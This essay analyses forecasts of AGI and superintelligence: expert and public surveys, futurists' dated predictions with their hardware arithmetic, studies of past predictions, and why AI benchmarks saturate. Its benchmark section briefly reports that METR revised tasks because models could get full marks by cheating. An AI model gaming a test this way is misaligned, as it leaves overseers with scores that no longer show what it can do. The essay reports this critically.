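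The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the panel's forecasts for AGI from April and May 2026. AGI here means a commercial system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI will arrive before 2100 and, if it does, a median year of 2050. Superforecasters gave the same 80% chance and a median year of 2047.

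It's easy to misread 2050 as the year by which the experts think AGI is as likely as not. An 80% chance of AGI before 2100, with half of that by 2050, makes only 40% by 2050. The experts put three quarters of the conditional probability before 2065, so even odds come somewhere in the late 2050s. (This treats the panel's medians as though one person had given them all, which is only roughly right.)

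The volunteers on Metaculus expect AGI much sooner. Grace and colleagues report that the platform's median forecast was 2039 in 2023 and 2031 in 2025. In July 2026, the median was October 2032 for the "first general AI system" and August 2028 for a "weakly general" one. If the 2025 figure belongs to the first of these questions, the median moved slightly later during a year of rapid progress in AI. Some of the gap between Metaculus and the Forecasting Research Institute's panel must come from the panel's demanding definition, but nobody has asked the same people both questions.

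### Why the wording moves the date by decades

The difference between the dates for all tasks and all occupations in the AI Impacts surveys is hard to defend. An occupation is a set of tasks, so once machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every occupation too. The date for all occupations should therefore be no later than the date for all tasks, but in 2023 it was 69 years later. AI Impacts randomly assigned each person's questions, so a difference in opinion between the two groups can't explain the gap.

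Grace and colleagues don't know why people gave later dates for automating occupations than for automating tasks. They mention that only the people asked about tasks had to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The people asked about occupations first considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, then named a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking of the hardest case first could well have led them to give later dates, but so could a feeling that a job is more than its tasks.

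Forecasts also depend on whether a survey asks for years or for probabilities. In 2023, respondents asked for the year in which high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would be 50% likely put it 17 years away, while the answers of those asked for probabilities in set years implied 34 years. Zhang and colleagues found an effect of similar size in 2019, and no one has shown which question produces more accurate forecasts.

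Grace and colleagues also tried a third approach, extrapolating a trend from survey answers. They asked researchers how much of the way to human level their own area had come since they started working in it, and projected the same pace forward. The median projection reached human level in 19 years. The 2023 survey can therefore support a date of about 2042, 2047 or 2116 as "what AI researchers think", depending on which question is quoted.

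Changes between surveys are more informative than the dates they give, much as the slope of METR's trend is more trustworthy than its level. AI Impacts has kept its wording nearly constant, and both of its dates have moved earlier since 2022. Sarma and colleagues argue that this shift is stronger evidence because prediction markets and models based on computing power moved in the same direction. However, the forecasters behind these methods read one another's work, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they worked independently.

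### Forecasts that reality has begun to test

Donald Michie's 1972 poll is old enough to check. Michie, an AI researcher, asked 67 British and American computer scientists when computers would show intelligence "at adult human level". Gruetzemacher and colleagues note that most of those who answered said fifty years or more, while a minority expected it within twenty. The majority's forecast was fairly accurate, and much better than those of the prominent researchers who had promised quick success. But this is one poll, and "fifty years or more" is a safe answer because it would also have been right if computers still had not reached that level by 2100.

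Recent panels have done worse on benchmarks. In April 2026 the longest 80% time horizon on METR's tasks was 1.5 hours, and the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how long it would be by the end of the year. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview with a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. Almost all the growth the experts expected by December happened within three weeks.

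The experts' figure implies a doubling about every seven months, which is the long-run pace of METR's chart. The experts may not have extrapolated that trend, but like the people who did, they missed the faster growth since 2024.

They were even more cautious about the longer run. The median expert gave even odds that a model will reach an 80% horizon of eight hours by 2030. Going from 1.5 hours to eight takes about two and a half doublings, so this forecast implies a doubling time of roughly 18 to 23 months, far longer than any METR has measured. The superforecasters expected models to reach eight hours by 2028. Experts may have good reasons to expect a slowdown, but the Forecasting Research Institute concluded in another 2026 report that its median expert was probably underestimating progress substantially.

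Expert forecasts sometimes move later. AI Impacts asked about 18 specific tasks in 2016, and respondents in 2022 and 2023 gave later dates for 15 of them. Underestimating progress on a benchmark also doesn't show that someone's date for AGI is too late, since they can be wrong about the speed of progress on software tasks but right that some other ability will take decades.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues sensibly included four questions that would resolve within about three years, such as whether fully self-driving cars would be available by the end of 2021, to test how good their respondents were at forecasting. But the same respondents gave a median estimate of fifty years for when AI could do 99% of all paid human tasks, and skill at three-year forecasts is only weak evidence that they can forecast that far ahead.

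### What changes when the question is about superintelligence

Few surveys ask about superintelligence, and those that do mostly ask how soon it would follow human-level AI. Müller and Bostrom's respondents gave a median probability of 10% that it would arrive within two years of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and 75% that it would arrive within thirty. The groups again differed widely, with the highly cited authors giving 5% and 50% and the people from the AGI conferences giving 15% and 90%. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, the median probabilities for AI "vastly better than humans across all professions" were 10% within two years of HLMI and 60% within thirty.

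Respondents in that survey also assessed the argument for an intelligence explosion, which holds that if AI did nearly all research, technological progress could become more than ten times faster in under five years. The median respondent gave the argument about an even chance of being broadly correct. However, the median probability of a dramatic speed-up within two years of HLMI was only 20%. Grace and colleagues conclude that the typical respondent doesn't expect an intelligence explosion but takes the possibility seriously.

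Estimating a date for superintelligence from these answers also requires a date for HLMI, which depends on how the question is framed. If HLMI has a 50% chance of arriving by 2047, and superintelligence has a 60% chance of following within thirty years, there is at least a 30% chance of superintelligence by 2077. Using the all-occupations date of 2116 instead gives at least a 30% chance by 2146.

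Metaculus forecasters expect a much shorter gap, with a median of about 30 months in July 2025. The disagreement is larger than the difference between the numbers, because the Metaculus forecasters expect more progress in less time. Metaculus measures the gap from a weak form of AGI, while AI Impacts measures it from the point when machines can do every task better than people.

A few pollsters have asked researchers directly when they expect superintelligence. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), an article on a Romanian technology site, describes a poll of 103 AI researchers that the news outlet Cybernews ran in October 2026. About 21% expected superintelligence in six to ten years and 13% in more than 25. About 6% thought it already existed, and 22% thought AGI did. The poll is too small to be much evidence about the date, but it shows how hard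 it would be to settle a bet on it. If one researcher in five thinks AGI has arrived and most of the others disagree, even though they can all use the same machines today, they are unlikely to agree on the year a machine became superintelligent.

The Forecasting Research Institute deals with this problem by formally defining its AGI question as when more than half of its panelists will agree that AGI exists. This makes the question possible to settle, but the forecast is then about the panelists' opinions rather than about the machines themselves. The two are easy to confuse. In an earlier round, the institute asked panelists what share of the panel would later choose each of several scenarios as the best description of AI in 2030, and the average expert's answer for the "rapid" scenario was 23%. According to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*, the institute first reported this as the probability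 of rapid progress, then corrected the wording after criticism. A panel would be even less reliable for deciding whether superintelligence exists, because its members might have to assess work that none of them can follow.

No forecasts of AGI have resolved yet, so forecasters can only point to their records on other questions. Past events such as Deep Blue's chess victory each involved one skill, and someone who predicted a hundred of them well might have no insight into what happens when a machine outperforms people at everything, including research.

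Surveys that ask what such machines would do ask only about the broad outcome. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, the median chance that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power was 10%, and the mean was 18%. In an earlier study that Grace and colleagues cite, superforecasters gave a median of 0.38% for extinction from AI by 2100, and AI experts gave 3%. The earlier study's questions were narrower, which explains some of the difference from the AI Impacts survey. But the superforecasters and AI experts answered identically worded questions and still differed by a factor of eight.

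### Whether surveys only repeat an older belief

*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) traces present expectations of AGI, including the answers experts give in surveys, to the movement that grew up around Vinge's singularity and the ideas of the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Its main example is Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom rejected Vinge's and Kurzweil's arguments and relied on expert surveys for his dates instead. But Fisher and Severini argue that belief in the singularity was common among the respondents, so the surveys reintroduced it with "an air of scientific credibility".

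People who answer a questionnaire about AGI probably already think AGI is worth discussing, and about 68% of Müller and Bostrom's respondents came from conferences that the two had organised or hosted. This selection bias is a fair criticism of the headline figure but a weaker explanation of the whole result. One of those conferences, on the philosophy of AI, attracted many critics of ambitious claims, and its participants still gave a median of 2048. The highly cited authors, who were not selected for an interest in the singularity, gave 2050.

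The later surveys are less open to the charge of selection bias, because AI Impacts recruits by publication record and found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates in 2023. But experts who have never attended such a conference may still have absorbed the same expectations from colleagues, books and earlier polls. Grace and colleagues' comparison of forecasts gives some reason to worry about this. Formal models of AI progress had produced median dates from 2052 to beyond the year 3000, while forecasts by judgement, excluding the question about all occupations, lay between 2031 and 2060. The forecasters may agree because they know things that the models omit, or because they've heard the same dates. Copying is easier to see in language models. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 of them AI Impacts' extinction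 question and warns that their answers probably echo published expert polls.

Defenders of surveys reply that a pooled guess is still better than a single one. If error means squared distance from the truth, this is a matter of algebra. For guesses xᵢ with average m, and a true date T,

(m − T)² = average of (xᵢ − T)² − average of (xᵢ − m)²

The last term can't be negative, so the squared error of the average guess is never larger than the average squared error of the individual guesses, and pooling helps more when people disagree more. Suppose two people guess 2040 and 2080, and superintelligence arrives in 2030. Their squared errors are 100 and 2,500, which average 1,300, while the pooled guess of 2060 has a squared error of 900. The pooled guess is still thirty years off, though, and the person who guessed 2040 did much better. The smaller average error is a good reason to prefer a survey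 to a single futurist when nobody knows which futurist to trust, but it doesn't show that the survey is close.

How much pooling helps also depends on whether forecasters make their mistakes independently. If n forecasters have errors of typical size σ, and any two errors have a correlation of ρ, the typical error of their average is σ√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n). For 1,600 forecasters, this is a fortieth of σ if their errors are independent, but about 71% of σ if the correlation is 0.5, and adding another ten thousand people would hardly reduce the latter. No one can measure that correlation for AGI or superintelligence until some of the forecasts have resolved. AI Impacts had almost four times as many respondents in 2023 as in 2022, which made its estimate of the average opinion more precise but did not reduce the errors that respondents share.

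## The futurists' dated predictions of superintelligence

Surveys collect dates but rarely the reasoning behind them. Futurists who predict a date for superintelligence under their own names usually publish their argument as well, so readers can check the reasoning and, for older predictions, compare the date with what happened.

### Sixty years of dates

In 1965, Good thought it "more probable than not" that an ultraintelligent machine would be built in the twentieth century. In 1993, Vinge predicted superintelligence between 2005 and 2030. He gave calendar years because Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years, and a prediction of "within thirty years" can be repeated indefinitely. *The Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2010) kept the same window and called the singularity the most likely outcome short of a catastrophe.

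Other writers tied their dates more closely to computing power. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), the roboticist Hans Moravec asked when a cheap computer would match a brain. Bostrom set out a case for expecting superhuman AI in the first third of this century in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998). In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Ray Kurzweil predicted that in 2029 a machine would pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a computer from a person by conversation, and that the singularity would come in 2045.

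Since 2024, investors and heads of AI companies have given much nearer dates. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published his essay series *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. That month, Masayoshi Son told the shareholders of SoftBank, his investment company, to expect a machine 10,000 times smarter than people. Elon Musk, who controls the AI company xAI, has given several dates. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, gave one at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026.

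| Who and when | Prediction | Date | Reasoning | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine | By 2000 | Personal judgement | Wrong |
| Vinge, 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence | 2005 to 2030 | Mostly the trend in hardware | Open |
| Moravec, 1998 | Cheap computers powerful enough for humanlike robots | 2020s | Size of the brain and price of computing | Roughly right about the hardware |
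| Bostrom, 1998 | A case for superhuman AI | By about 2033 | Hardware and progress in neuroscience | Open |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | A machine passes the Turing test | 2029 | Price of computing and study of the brain | Open under the strict rules of his bet |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | The singularity | 2045 | Price of computing | Open |
| Musk, March 2024 | AI smarter than any single person | 2025 | Speed of recent progress | Wrong on most readings |
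| Aschenbrenner, June 2024 | AGI, then superintelligence | 2027, then by 2030 | Growth in computing, then automated AI research | Open |
| Son, June 2024 | AI 10,000 times smarter than people | About 2035 | Expected growth of AI | Open, with no agreed unit |
| Musk, January 2026 | AI smarter than any single person | End of 2026 or 2027 | Speed of recent progress | Open |
| Altman, February 2026 | Early versions of superintelligence | About 2028 | OpenAI's view of current progress | Open |

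In a 2008 postscript, Bostrom explained that he had meant only to present the case for superintelligence by 2033, and that he put the chance of it below 50%. Whether Kurzweil's Turing test prediction has come true depends on the test's rules. In a 2025 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, people who chatted for five minutes with GPT-4.5 and a human picked GPT-4.5 as the human more often than the actual human. But the rules of Kurzweil's bet on 2029 with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor require interviews lasting hours.

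The only prediction in the table that has already come roughly true, Moravec's, is about hardware.

### From one retina to a whole brain

Moravec and Kurzweil estimated how much computing a brain does, then extrapolated the falling price of computing to predict when that much would be affordable. Moravec started from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because biologists understand it well and robot vision programs do a similar job.

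1. The retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second.
2. A vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection. Matching the retina therefore takes 10^6 × 10 × 100 = 10^9 instructions a second.
3. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the brain takes about 10^14 instructions a second.

The third step is doubtful because it assumes that the rest of the brain does as much computing per cubic centimetre as the retina does. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalls getting 10^12 in the early 1970s by counting switching operations, and 10^13 in the 1980s by scaling up from the retina by number of neurons. He later scaled by volume instead, because neurons in the brain tend to be larger than those in the retina, and got 10^14.

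Moravec checked that figure against Deep Blue, whose chess chips did work equivalent to about 3 × 10^12 instructions a second, a thirtieth of his estimate for the brain. He found it plausible that Garry Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, which would explain why the two were so evenly matched. This is weak support for the estimate, because nobody knows enough about how people play chess to rule out a much smaller fraction. If the brain did 10^17 operations a second, Kasparov would have been using about one part in 30,000.

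Bostrom used 10^14 as a lower bound on the brain's computing power and estimated an upper bound by counting signals. He multiplied 10^11 neurons by 5,000 connections per neuron, 100 signals per second per connection and 5 bits per signal to get 2.5 × 10^17, which he rounded to 10^17. Kurzweil's figure of 10^16 and the 10^15 that Erdil uses both lie between these bounds.

Some researchers thought even this range was too narrow. Vinge describes a 1992 workshop where a minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than most people believe. In that case, the computers of the time might have been ten orders of magnitude less powerful than a brain. Vinge conceded that if the minority was right, the singularity might never happen.

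### How far the date moves

A factor of 1,000 is about ten doublings, so an error of that size in the estimate of the brain's computing power moves the date by about ten years if computing power doubles every year, and by about fifteen if it doubles every 18 months. Bostrom started from the fastest supercomputer of December 1997, which did 1.5 × 10^12 operations a second, and got these dates for a supercomputer that matches a brain.

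| Operations a second in a brain | Doubling every 12 months | Doubling every 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| 10^14 | 2004 | 2008 |
| 10^17 | 2015 | 2024 |

(The gaps are a year longer than the formula gives, probably because he rounded.)

The argument can therefore hold even if it is badly wrong about the brain, which is its main attraction. The hardware also arrived about when Bostrom expected. IBM's Blue Gene/L reached 2.6 × 10^14 operations a second in 2005, and China's Sunway TaihuLight reached about 10^17 in 2016. Neither machine led to human-level AI, and Bostrom wrote in 2005 that there seemed to have been no dramatic breakthrough in general AI. Scientists were using the biggest machines for tasks such as physical simulation, and nobody had a program that would have given one human-level intelligence.

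On software, Bostrom offered what he called a wild guess that neuroscientists would understand the brain's basic principles well enough to copy them by about 2012. He also thought that backpropagation, a method of training neural networks by working backwards from their errors, did not scale well beyond a few thousand neurons. Today's language models all depend on backpropagation, and their developers didn't need a detailed understanding of the brain. Bostrom was right that learning systems would get much better with more computing power, but he was wrong about which kind of system would do so.

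Moravec's supervisor John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, held in the 1970s that existing computers were fast enough and that the field needed theoretical breakthroughs, which he jokingly put at two Newtons and three Einsteins. Moravec had some evidence against this view. Programs that could follow a white line needed about a million instructions a second, and programs that could follow a road needed a hundred million. Programs that learned to read unusual typefaces appeared only once ordinary computers had passed a similar speed. These examples show that hardware was holding back machine vision and text recognition, but not that enough hardware will produce the remaining abilities. Moravec acknowledged that his data covered only computers far less powerful than a brain.

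### The price of a brain

Moravec asked when the hardware needed to imitate a human would cost about $1,000, because he thought nobody would tie up a $20 million supercomputer to imitate one human when millions of inexpensive humans were available. In the 1980s he had expected 10^13 operations a second to cost $10,000 by about 2020 or 2030. By the late 1990s he had raised the requirement to 10^14 operations a second for $1,000, but his date was still around 2030 because prices had started to fall faster.

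The price curve held up well for a while. Grace (2015) found Moravec's 1997 graph fairly consistent with actual prices. The graph implied that a billion operations a second would cost about $1 in 2015, and she estimated the actual price at $3. In late 2022 Nvidia began selling the RTX 4090, a graphics card that did about 8 × 10^13 ordinary calculations a second for $1,600. That is about 5 × 10^13 a second for $1,000, or half of Moravec's estimate for a brain.

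Moravec's economic reasoning was less accurate. AI companies now spend billions of dollars on computers to develop their models, which he thought nobody would do. They can afford to because one trained model can serve millions of customers. Moravec noticed in the same paper that developers could train a program once on a large computer and then copy it, but he still assumed that an artificial mind would have to cost less than one person.

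### How Kurzweil got to 2045

Kurzweil expects the doubling time of computing per dollar to keep shrinking. In Scientific American's *merging of mind and machine*, he wrote that computing per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time of writing. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, an appendix to his 2005 book, extends this pattern. It predicts that $1,000 would buy 10^16 calculations a second, his estimate of the capacity of one human brain, in 2023, and that one cent would buy the same amount in 2037.

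AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs the further calculation that gave Kurzweil his date for the singularity. He assumes ten billion human brains, which together do 10^26 calculations a second. He expects $1,000 to buy 10^17 calculations a second in the early 2030s, so if the world spends a trillion dollars a year on computing, it will add 10^9 × 10^17 = 10^26, as much as all those brains. By the mid-2040s, he expects $1,000 to buy 10^26, so a year's spending will add 10^35. Kurzweil put the singularity at 2045 because the machine intelligence created that year would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence today.

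AI Impacts objects that it is unclear why the threshold should be the equivalent of a billion human races. If machines matching the whole human race appear in the early 2030s, they should already transform society. Lowering the threshold to one human race would bring the date forward by more than a decade, and the price curve gives no reason to prefer either threshold.

Computing per dollar has also grown more slowly than Kurzweil predicted. For $1,000 to go from buying 10^17 calculations a second to buying 10^26 in about 13 years, computing per dollar has to double every five months. Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI estimated in 2022 that it was doubling about every two and a half years for graphics processors, the chips that AI companies mostly use. The RTX 4090 provided about a two-hundredth of the computing that Kurzweil had expected $1,000 to buy by 2023. If prices keep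 falling at the rate that Hobbhahn and Besiroglu found, $1,000 will buy 10^26 calculations a second in about 2125, eighty years later than Kurzweil's forecast requires. Calculations at lower precision, which AI programs can often use, are several times cheaper, but using them removes only a few of the roughly forty doublings needed.

Superintelligence won't necessarily come eighty years late, because companies have made up for slower price declines by spending far more, and researchers have found algorithms that need less computing. If these changes bring superintelligence by 2045, Kurzweil will have been right about the year for reasons his calculation left out.

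A deeper problem is that the calculation predicts only an amount of hardware. In a talk for the website Edge, Kurzweil admitted that whether the software would exist was more controversial than whether the computers would. Even with the right software, the argument relies on a single known link between computing and intelligence, which is that a brain's worth of computing can support a human mind. A thousand times as much might support a thousand such minds, one that thinks a thousand times faster, or something of a different quality, and the price curve doesn't show which. "A billion times more powerful" therefore describes only calculations per second. In a 2024 profile carried by the NZ Herald, Kurzweil said that if people create something thousands or millions of times more powerful than the brain, they can't anticipate what it will do.

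Kurzweil's description of the singularity has changed too. In 2005 he described it as the moment when technical progress becomes too fast for unenhanced people to follow. The publisher's summary of his 2024 book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, predicts superintelligent AI in the 2030s and describes the singularity as people connecting their brains to AI and becoming a million times more intelligent by 2045. So 2045 is probably at least five years later than Kurzweil's date for superintelligence.

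### Armstrong and Sotala's study of past predictions

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) draws on a database of 257 AI predictions made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date. Armstrong reduced each of these 95 to a single year for human-level AI, taking the midpoint when someone gave a range. If a prediction gave a date only for superintelligence, he used that date unchanged. The study is therefore mostly about human-level AI and can't show whether people are worse at dating superintelligence than human-level AI.

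Armstrong and Sotala labelled 62 of the predictions as expert, and 21 of those (34%) put AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of the 33 others (39%). The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. They concluded that there was no sign that experts did any better than anyone else, and that everyone should be much less certain. They had expected this because experts tend to do well when they get quick feedback, and people who predict AI get almost none.

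They also tested the suspicion that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, just in time to save them from death. Kevin Kelly, an editor of *Wired* magazine, had formulated this as a "law" in 2007. Of 55 predictions by people whose life expectancy could be estimated, only 12 fell within five years of the predictor's expected death. Later work with an edited version of the data, AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, found almost no correlation between a person's age and the number of years they expected to wait for AI.

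The comparison of experts with non-experts turned out to be a mistake. Grace (2016) explains in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that the database had no column for whether the predictor was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded how each person reached their prediction, and counted as experts the entries marked "expert authority". An AI researcher who gave a detailed argument would have been counted as a non-expert. Kurzweil, Moravec and Good each appear in both groups. Sotala (2016) confirmed in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that a misunderstanding about what his coding of the data meant had led to the false conclusion. He added that Grace could find the error only because he and Armstrong had published their data.

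Armstrong then regrouped the predictions by the predictor's field. The share of predictions that put AI 10 to 25 years away was 54% for AGI researchers, 47% for futurists, 27% for other AI researchers and 13% for everyone else. Half of the predictions from that last group put AI more than 75 years away. Armstrong warned that the data are very sparse, but they suggest that the familiar prediction of AI in twenty years is mainly a habit of people who work on AGI or write about the future.

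The resemblance between current predictions and failed ones is poor evidence that the current ones will fail too. A prediction made in 1990 could only have failed by 2012 if it gave a date within 22 years, so predictions that have already failed tend to be short-range, whether or not the reasoning behind them was bad.

AI Impacts removed duplicates, survey results and other unsuitable entries from the dataset and added some missing predictions, which reduced the total from 95 to 65. Among predictions made since 2000, the median date was 2033 for AGI researchers and 2051 for other AI researchers. Public statements tended to give dates about a decade earlier than surveys of similar people, although about half of the individual comparisons showed no clear difference. People with a surprising date have more reason to announce it, so a table of famous predictions will probably show earlier dates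 than the field as a whole expects.

The six predictions from before 1980 in the edited data all expected AI within thirty years, which may explain part of AI's reputation for early overconfidence. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* points out that Donald Michie's 1972 poll had ten times as many respondents, and they were apparently more pessimistic.

### Forecasters with a stake in the date

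Most of the people now giving the nearest dates would profit from being believed. Altman's company raises money from investors who expect very powerful AI. Son's SoftBank is one of those investors and controls the chip designer Arm. Musk's xAI competes for the same money, and Aschenbrenner later started an investment fund based on his view of AI. Kurzweil works for Google, which develops AI, and Moravec co-founded the robotics company Seegrid. Good's date was wrong even though he, like Vinge and Bostrom in 1998, was an academic without a comparable stake.

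An interest like this is a reason to give little weight to a forecaster's confidence, but it matters less when the forecaster publishes an argument that others can check, as Aschenbrenner did. He estimated how much computing and better algorithms had contributed to the four-year improvement from GPT-2 to GPT-4, which he compared to a preschooler becoming a clever high-school student. He then projected a similar jump by 2027 and argued that AI systems able to do AI research would quickly go much further. Critics can dispute the comparison with schoolchildren or question whether the trend will last. Altman offered much less to check when he said that the world might be only a couple of years from early versions of true superintelligence.

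In March 2024, Musk wrote that AI would probably be smarter than any single person in 2025 and smarter than all people combined by 2029. In January 2026, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, he gave the end of 2026 or 2027 for the first milestone and 2030 or 2031 for the second. His dates had slipped by one to two years in 22 months, so both milestones were still nearly as far away as before. Vinge and Kurzweil deserve some credit by comparison, because they have kept to their dates and their predictions can therefore be proved wrong.

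### Writers who reject such dates

Kelly doubts that the predicted event makes sense. In a 2017 essay for *Wired*, *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, he argues that intelligence isn't a single quantity. People and animals have many kinds of thinking in different proportions. A squirrel, for example, can remember the locations of thousands of nuts better than a person can. He expects many new kinds of machine mind, each better than people at some things, but he doesn't expect any of them to rank above humanity on a single scale.

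This is a good objection to Son's prediction, because nobody can say what would be 10,000 times larger. It is a weaker objection to Bostrom's definition, which needs no single scale. A machine could be superintelligent by outperforming people in virtually every domain separately, and Kelly would have to show that something prevents one system from doing so. He argues that every design involves trade-offs. That is true of machines with a fixed amount of energy and material, but a data centre can use far more of both than a human brain can.

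Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, accepts that machines will eventually surpass people in every domain. He rejects the near-term dates because he thinks large language models don't understand the physical world adequately and can't plan well, and that making them bigger won't fix either problem. He also has a stake in the question, because he left Meta to found a company developing a different kind of AI.

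Armstrong and Sotala distinguish between "grind" and "insight". Grind is work that mostly needs money and effort, such as making chips denser, and people can predict fairly well how long it will take. They can't predict when someone will have a new insight, which is why mathematicians seldom announce when they will solve a famous problem. Moravec's and Kurzweil's dates, and to a large extent Aschenbrenner's, depend on the remaining work being grind, but LeCun thinks it includes at least one missing insight. If he is right, neither he nor anyone extending the trend in computing power can predict when superintelligence will arrive.

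## Why tests built on human performance stop measuring above it

A forecaster who correctly predicted the year superintelligence arrived would still need a way to confirm its arrival and measure how far it exceeded people. Existing AI tests do this badly because people write the problems, attempt them to set a standard of comparison, and decide which answers are correct.

### Problems, baselines and answer keys

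Test writers usually need to know the answers, so they leave out problems that nobody can solve. They can recruit specialists to make the test harder, but a system that matches the best specialist in every field will still answer nearly everything, and its score will no longer measure how good it is.

A perfect test score gives a minimum for a model's ability but no maximum. Suppose a model correctly answers all 43 problems on a test. A model with a 93% chance on each problem would do this about once in 23 attempts, so the result is compatible with any success rate from roughly 93% up. In the kind of statistical model behind Epoch AI's capability index, the chance of success is 1/(1 + e^−(θ − d)), where θ is the AI model's ability and d is the problem's difficulty. A 93% success rate puts ability 2.6 units above difficulty, and a 100% success rate puts it infinitely far above.

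The answer key can also be wrong. If 2% of the answers are wrong, a perfect system will score 98%, and a worse system that shares the authors' mistakes could beat it. In June 2026, Epoch AI released a version of its mathematics test FrontierMath that addressed errors in 42% of the problems.

Human baselines become more expensive as tasks get longer. One of METR's tasks is to write software that matches payments across time zones and currencies, and *The latest AI scaling graph* reports that it took experts an average of 23 hours and 37 minutes. At $150 an hour, a rate METR has used elsewhere, a single attempt at a month-long task would cost about $25,000, and METR would need several people to complete it. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR already relies on an "exceedingly small, biased sample of their peers". If no one can do a task, there is no human time to measure, and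 nobody could check a guess that it would take a thousand people a century.

METR uses programs instead of human graders to score most tasks, but people still have to write those programs. When METR revised its tasks in January 2026, it changed or removed some because the instructions were confusing, the scoring was faulty, or a model could easily get full marks by cheating. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* describes the opposite problem from the same month, in which agents lost marks for aiming at the score their instructions told them to reach.

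Tasks that require judgment are even harder to grade. Newsroom America reports that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments in METR's November 2026 tests. That is probably a real weakness in current models. But if human experts set the correct scores, a model that judged arguments better than the experts would also lose marks wherever it disagreed with them.

### How long recent tests lasted

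Three tests that their authors designed to be hard for AI show how quickly scores can rise.

| Test | Released | Best AI score around release | Later score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | A few per cent | About 85% in February 2026 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | July 2025 | About 5% | 97.6% in September 2026 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 0.5% | 62.7% or 99.9% in September 2026 |

ARC-AGI-2 is a set of visual puzzles from the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation. In spring 2025, *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* said that current models were almost completely unable to solve these puzzles, which often take a person a few minutes. Less than a year later, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think solved most of them.

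FrontierMath Tier 4, a test made of research-level mathematics problems, stayed useful for only 14 months, as scores rose from 5% to 97.6%. The scores in the table come from slightly different versions of the test, Epoch AI's original with 50 problems and its corrected one with 43, but that change is too small to explain the rise. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which set the later score, then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch AI declared the test saturated. OpenAI's publication *GPT-6 Astra* rounds the score to 98% and also reports 100% on ExploitBench, a test of building working cyberattacks.

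ARC-AGI-3 puts an AI system into an unfamiliar game without instructions, and the system has to work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all of the games. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30% in July 2026. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored either 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the software that connected it to the game. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* explains that the standard version deleted Astra's reasoning after every move, while the other version kept it. The standard version is fairer for comparing companies, and scores on it can still rise considerably. But a person playing the game would remember their reasoning, so the 99.9% score may be the better comparison with people.

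The percentage also doesn't show how far Astra exceeded people, because it can't go above 100%. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, Astra used 51.7% fewer moves per level than human players on average. The number of moves can keep falling as systems improve, at least until one finds the shortest possible solution. So test designers can sometimes measure superhuman performance by recording how efficiently a system succeeds, as well as whether it does.

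None of these scores proves that Astra is generally intelligent. ARC Prize points out that its games are closed and follow fixed rules, unlike most of life. A test that stays useful for a year gives forecasters only a few points for a trend line. Epoch AI's index gets around this by linking old tests to new ones, but someone still has to write the harder tests.

### The ceiling of METR's task suite

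METR's time horizon was meant to last longer than ordinary tests, and it did, but it has the same kind of ceiling. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) explains that METR needs some tasks that a model can do and some that it can't. If a model succeeds at most of the longest tasks, the fitted curve that gives its horizon crosses 50% beyond the data, at a point that depends largely on the shape of curve METR chose.

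In January 2026, METR revised its task suite to include 31 tasks that take people at least eight hours, up from 14. In its February progress report, METR (2026) already described the larger suite as "nearly saturated". Only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, according to Metavert. METR runs each task six times, which gives 30 attempts at those five tasks, but a model often succeeds every time at one task and fails every time at another. The 30 attempts therefore provide little more information than five observations, and a single task can change the success rate by 20 percentage points.

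This is why METR added its warning about values above 16 hours when it published a result for Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026. It gave the model's time horizon as "at least 16 hours", with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. David Rein of METR had already told readers of the chart, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it".

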